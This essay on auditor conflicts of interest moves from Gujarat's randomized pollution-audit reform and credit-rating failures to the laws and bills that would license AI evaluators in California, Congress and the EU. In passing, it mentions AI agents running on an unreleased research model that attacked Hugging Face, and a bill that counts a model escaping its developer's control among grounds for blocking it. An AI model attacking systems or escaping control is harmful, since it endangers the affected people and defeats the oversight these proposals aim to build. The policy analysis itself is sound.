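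### Auditing 473 factories

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to both the factory and the state regulator. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to work as an auditor.

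The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. About nine in ten factories in the study were textile plants, where a proper audit would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, so some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran through 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the usual system. For the other 233 they changed four things:

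1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose the auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. **Pooled payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. **Random re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
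4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of the factories under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look implausible.

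| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them than at those that had, so the improvement can't have come just from attracting more honest auditors.

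About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This pattern fits the way the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but it usually did so, or cut off the utilities, when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

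A few very dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the difference in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

Because every factory in the reformed group got all the reforms, the experiment can't separate their effects. Auditors' readings in that group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect, but something else may have changed at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to bribe the people who re-check them. The results come from one heavily industrial part of one Indian state, where the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders.

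Pollution audits suited the reform unusually well because their readings, unlike predictions about mortgages, could be checked within days. A college could return to the same chimney, use the same equipment and compare its reading with the auditor's.

### An illustration of the inspector's choice

A simple inequality shows why the parts of the package needed one another. A paid inspector gains from passing a client who should fail when

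added chance of keeping the client × value of the contract > chance of a re-check × penalty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client's future business is worth $100,000 in profit to an inspector. The client has a 40% chance of returning after an honest fail and a 90% chance after a false pass, so a false pass raises that chance by 50 percentage points. The regulator re-checks 2% of reports, and an inspector caught in a false pass loses $200,000.

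| Arrangement | Gain from a false pass | Expected penalty | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the inspector, 2% re-checks | 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 | 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 | Yes |
| Client chooses the inspector, 20% re-checks | $50,000 | 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment, 2% re-checks | 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000 | $4,000 | Yes, slightly |
| Random assignment, 20% re-checks | $5,000 | $40,000 | No |

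Random assignment shrinks the added chance of keeping the client, though only to 0.05 here because the client might complain to whoever makes the assignments. Pooled payment reduces the value of what the client can give or withhold, but some value remains if the client also supplies something besides the fee, such as the free computing credits that AI developers give METR. Re-checks raise the chance of being caught. Accuracy pay raises the penalty because a false report costs the inspector a bonus. A generous fee also raises it because an inspector who is struck off has more to lose.

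A government might prefer to raise only the penalty, which costs it nothing until it catches someone. In the first row, deterring a false pass would take a penalty above $2.5 million, more than a small inspection firm could pay. Gujarat's rules already included a severe penalty, but auditors had little reason to expect that anyone would measure the same chimney again.

The inequality leaves out honesty, which keeps some inspectors from cheating even when it pays. It also leaves out the money an inspector saves by inventing a reading instead of taking one, which probably mattered a great deal in Gujarat. It assumes that re-checking a false pass always exposes it. If re-checks expose only half of the false passes they cover, the expected penalty halves.

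### When reputation disciplines an inspector

Rating agencies used to answer worries about conflicts of interest by pointing to their reputations. Thomas McGuire, a former executive at Moody's, said in 1995 that preserving its track record was "our bread and butter". The argument is reasonable, since investors have no use for ratings that don't predict anything. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

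This works only if errors are discovered while the people responsible still have something to lose. A stock analyst's short-term forecast soon proves right or wrong, but a corporate bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating, when the analyst may have retired. Under Gujarat's usual system, a false reading might never be discovered, because the river carried waste from many factories and nobody went back to measure any one of them.

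Many of the mortgage ratings failed within a year or two, which should have been soon enough for the people involved to face consequences, but the fees and bonuses had already been paid. When one of Levin's witnesses questioned the terms of a deal, he or she was told "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

Investors lost money on bad ratings, but issuers chose the agencies, and an issuer may prefer an agency with a reputation for leniency. At the end of 2011, after the downgrades and the official inquiries, the same three agencies still produced about 91% of ratings for mortgage securities and similar products, according to an SEC estimate that Franken quoted. All three had failed at once, so issuers who wanted an established name had few alternatives. When the Justice Department sued S&P for fraud in 2013, the company cited an earlier ruling that its claims of independence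 and objectivity were "mere puffery", the legal term for advertising that no reasonable person would rely on. The judge let the case proceed.

Re-checks can make reputation more useful by exposing errors early. A regulator can't know in advance whether a 20-year bond will default, but it could pay a second agency, chosen at random, to rate the bond from the same data. A large gap between the two ratings would not prove that either was wrong, since honest analysts disagree. But if an agency repeatedly rated its paying clients higher than the second agency did, the regulator would have reason to be suspicious years before any of the bonds fell due.

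## Laws and bills that would license AI evaluators

The newest American rules for AI let developers choose their own auditors, much as Gujarat's usual system let factories choose their own pollution auditors. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. California will approve private auditors, but developers don't have to use them. Three bills in Congress would go much further and let the government block a model, but their sponsors disagree about whether private organisations or government staff should test it.

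| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | An auditor the company hires | The company |
| California's SB 813 | Signed into law | A state-approved private auditor, if the developer wants one | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill in Congress | Private verifiers | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
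| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Private verifiers | The government, which must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, unless the commerce secretary blocks the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, with changes promised | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer, unless the government convinces a court |
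| EU AI Act | In force | The AI Office or experts it appoints, plus evaluators the developer hires | The developer, unless the European Commission restricts or withdraws the model |

### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September 2026 without fixing any dates. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed on deadlines with the administration's Super Intelligence Force:

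- By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, and the auditors have no date by which to finish. A company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. The company writes those standards itself and chooses the auditor, and presumably it also pays the auditor and can replace it. None of the dated commitments covers what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the report.

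The best argument for the accord is that it could put auditors into six companies within weeks, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. A voluntary start would also show lawmakers which records auditors need and how long the work takes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen answered this argument in a letter to Senate leaders. They called voluntary commitments a step forward, but one that reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want mandatory audits and government-set standards.

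### California's approved verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish its application requirements and selection criteria for independent verification organisations and develop procedures for removing one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no deadline for approving any organisation, although some news reports said that California must certify the first ones by January 2028. If the agency approves its first organisation that month, that organisation's first annual report won't be due until 2029.

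A developer decides whether to hire a verifier and which one. The verifier may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The verifier also must not depend on the developer operationally. The agency will have to decide whether free computing credits, like those OpenAI gave METR, count as dependence.

Only the agency can withdraw a verifier's approval. Its procedures for doing so must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and weak cybersecurity, among other failings. A developer can't have a verifier's approval withdrawn over a finding it dislikes, but it can hire a different verifier next time.

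SB 813 gives verifiers no right of access, so they still have to negotiate it by contract. It also doesn't require them to publish their findings, including whether a model passed. Their annual reports to the agency and the legislature cover their methods, governance and any relevant changes in funding. Verifiers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. The law has no procedure for appealing a finding, presumably because a finding has no direct effect on release.

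Earlier versions of the bill would have given the findings more weight. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the attorney general would at first have approved private bodies to certify models. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A certificate could therefore have saved a developer a great deal of money in court. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

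A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may carry out a "covered" audit without registering, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An audit is covered only if it examines controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack may not be covered. That would spare small research groups the paperwork, but some of the most important tests would then be run without a registered auditor.

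### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, made the fullest case against SB 813 in a letter to McNerney five days before the bill's final passage. It argued that California was creating a class of official AI auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit, and that the agency might entrench methods that later turn out to be poor. It also complained that the bill demanded too little of auditors whose state approval would impress customers and courts. An applicant would not need a record of similar work, a recognised accreditation or independent validation of its methods.

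The complaint about qualifications is strong, and the final law answers only part of it. The agency must consider whether a verifier has enough technical expertise, and it can set stricter criteria than the statute does. But requiring accreditation and a long record would probably favour large accounting firms over the young non-profits that have done much of the serious testing so far. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, belongs to the association.

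The association also predicted that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. If a judge may treat an audit as evidence of care, a company without one would be expected to explain why. The association asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit can't be used to prove negligence. The final law doesn't contain one, though it rules out liability based solely on a failure to meet a standard set under the law. Supporters of auditing may welcome the pressure to get audited, since it gives developers a reason to hire verifiers even if the state doesn't require it.

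OpenAI is also a member of the association, but it supported both California laws on the day Newsom signed them and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

### What other state laws ask of developers

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, is a disclosure law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a gap left by Congress. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators and, when they release a model, how far those evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and doesn't require outside audits.

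In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. SB 813 may become one way to carry out that law, because an approved verifier could check whether a developer had kept the promises in its published framework. For now, the developer would have to request the check.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in late spring 2026. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described this as a setback for opponents of regulation, who had spent a year trying to keep Congress from acting. If Congress lets states go further than federal law, any state could still require audits.

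### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading federal bills. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). They took it from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, states would have lost the power to regulate model development for three years, and in return large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo an audit by a licensed private verifier twice a year (*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*).

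Trahan's revised bill keeps the private verifiers but leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers would presumably judge a developer largely by its own published promises, which would make it easier for developers that promise little to pass.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing, but the government would make the decision, so no private firm could veto a competitor's or a client's product. Officials would depend on the verifiers' evidence, however, and would need enough experts of their own to know when a verifier has missed something. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration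 already does. Companies would at least know in advance that they needed approval and which office to ask.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before developers released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

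Testing before internal use matters because a company may use its most capable models on its own systems for months before releasing them to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July mostly ran on an unreleased research model, so testing only before release would have come too late. SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

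In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The sponsors also promise civil penalties, due process for companies, and emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, that would be mid-2028.

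The present Congress almost certainly won't pass any of the three bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and have to be introduced again. The three are therefore best read as opening positions for the next Congress, and other proposals compete with them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted the power to block releases, along with a duty of care for AI companies, but that their draft would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing.

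### Anthropic's draft and the burden of going to court

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but not need a licence. They would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

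*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would have to prove all of this in court.

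Anthropic called these "sensible policies" that it had openly advocated since June. Its own experience supports the case for a strict test. The administration reportedly used export controls against Anthropic's models in 2026, and evaluation results seem to have had little influence on the decision. A defined threshold and a judge would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked or to favour its rival. A developer would also know what the government had to prove.

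Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The main difficulty is the word "imminent". An evaluator can show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but that doesn't show that anyone is about to use it. The government might rarely be able to meet the test before release, when blocking a model would do the most good.

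The reporting rule has a similar weakness. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it found the risk in the first week of a ten-week assessment, it could wait nine weeks to report it and still comply. The developer could also delay the deadline by supplying the last documents late. Starting the 72 hours when the evaluator discovers the risk would avoid both problems.

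The court requirement also determines which side a slow case hurts. If a developer needs a licence, as under MONITOR, its model stays off the market until the government approves it. The developer can generally ask a court to review a refusal, but it loses sales while it waits, and judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. Under Anthropic's draft the government would have to sue, so the developer could release its model while the case was pending unless the judge issued a temporary order blocking it. Since neither side will know at that point whether the evaluator is right, a legislature has to choose whether it would rather risk delaying a safe model or releasing a dangerous one.

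Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After the criticism, the company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Europe's panel and code of practice

In June 2026 the European Union appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel on AI, Stan reported. The EU's AI Act requires them to be independent of every AI developer. They must declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission selects them, so developers have no say in who serves.

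The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also use an alert to argue that a model belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class, models with "systemic risk". Neither the developer nor the Commission has to ask it first. An American evaluator could publish the same warning, but no agency would have a defined procedure for acting on it.

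After an alert, the process can go through three further stages:

1. The Commission evaluates the model, and may appoint outside experts to do it, including members of the panel.
2. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.
3. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

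The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Act doesn't require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so the first alert about a model may come after people have started using it. If the panel wants to compel a developer to hand over information, it has to ask the Commission to make the demand, and the Commission can refuse.

A separate code of practice, published in July 2025, covers outside evaluation before release. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show compliance with the Act. Signatories with a systemic-risk model agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders test it. They choose the outside evaluators themselves and agree to give them adequate access, information and time.

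A developer can skip outside testing only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, because few people can do this work. But it excuses developers from outside testing when evaluators are scarcest, and it gives them little reason to help train more.

### Public testers or a market of private ones

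Supporters of private verification think government rules will always lag behind the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, endorsed the July version of FRONTIER in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that lawmakers who try to write perfect rules will freeze those rules in place, and he favoured "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for what happens in the real world. Private firms can also pay more than a government agency and can specialise. If several firms test the same model, an official who wants to hide a bad result has to silence all of them.

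The market for private AI testing doesn't exist yet. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government do the testing first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private industry develops. Private testers would still need government approval, and the government would keep the authority to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions OpenAI's assumption, in a plan published in June, that private assessors could be built up from scratch. It suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers.

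The institute also points out that a pre-release gate can be enforced only as far as the agency behind it has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If, hypothetically, five developers each released a major model every three months, the government would have 20 models to test in a year. A team that spent six weeks on each could finish eight or nine, so the government would need at least three teams working without a break. SAFE would add models that companies use only internally to this workload. The Commerce Department's small testing centre would have to grow a great deal before it could do this work.

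If the licensing agency can't keep up, it will probably either leave models waiting in a queue while developers complain to Congress, or approve them after a cursory look. Private verifiers would ease the shortage of qualified staff only if they could find people the government could not, and both would be hiring from the same small pool.

### Delay, barriers to entry and unreliable tests

Developers have good reason to fear a slow approval process, since models become outdated so quickly. Compulsory audits could also protect the largest companies from new competitors. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance costs $1 million or more. Two audits a year, the frequency in FRONTIER's parent draft, would cost at least 4% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but a negligible share for a company with tens of billions.

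The usual answer is to exempt small companies. The parent draft would have required audits only for developers that trained very large models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, two such audits would cost about 0.4% of revenue. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also excluded companies with revenue below $50 million from its basic definition of a frontier developer, which the state laws don't do.

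Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before selling anything, and a developer that gives its models away may never earn much from them. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover both developers, though someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law applied.

Companies that operate in several places also worry about facing different rules in each. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American states and foreign governments disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover, and warned that such details have often held up legislation. A federal law that overrode the states would remove some of the duplication, but the groups that wrote to the Senate in September argue that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. As a more modest remedy, SB 813 directs California's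 agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept an audit done for another regulator if it meets California's requirements.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know. There is also little agreement on which risks matter most. A licence can establish that an evaluator is independent and competent without making its tests valid. If the law then attaches consequences to the result, a company could lose months of sales over a flawed test, or the public could rely on a pass that means very little.

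Those who want to act now can reply that developers will otherwise judge themselves with the same immature tests. Auditors can also check some things fairly reliably without predicting what a model might do, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported its incidents and kept its safeguards switched on. Lawmakers could attach penalties to those findings first, and wait for better evidence before making a model's release depend on a capability test alone.
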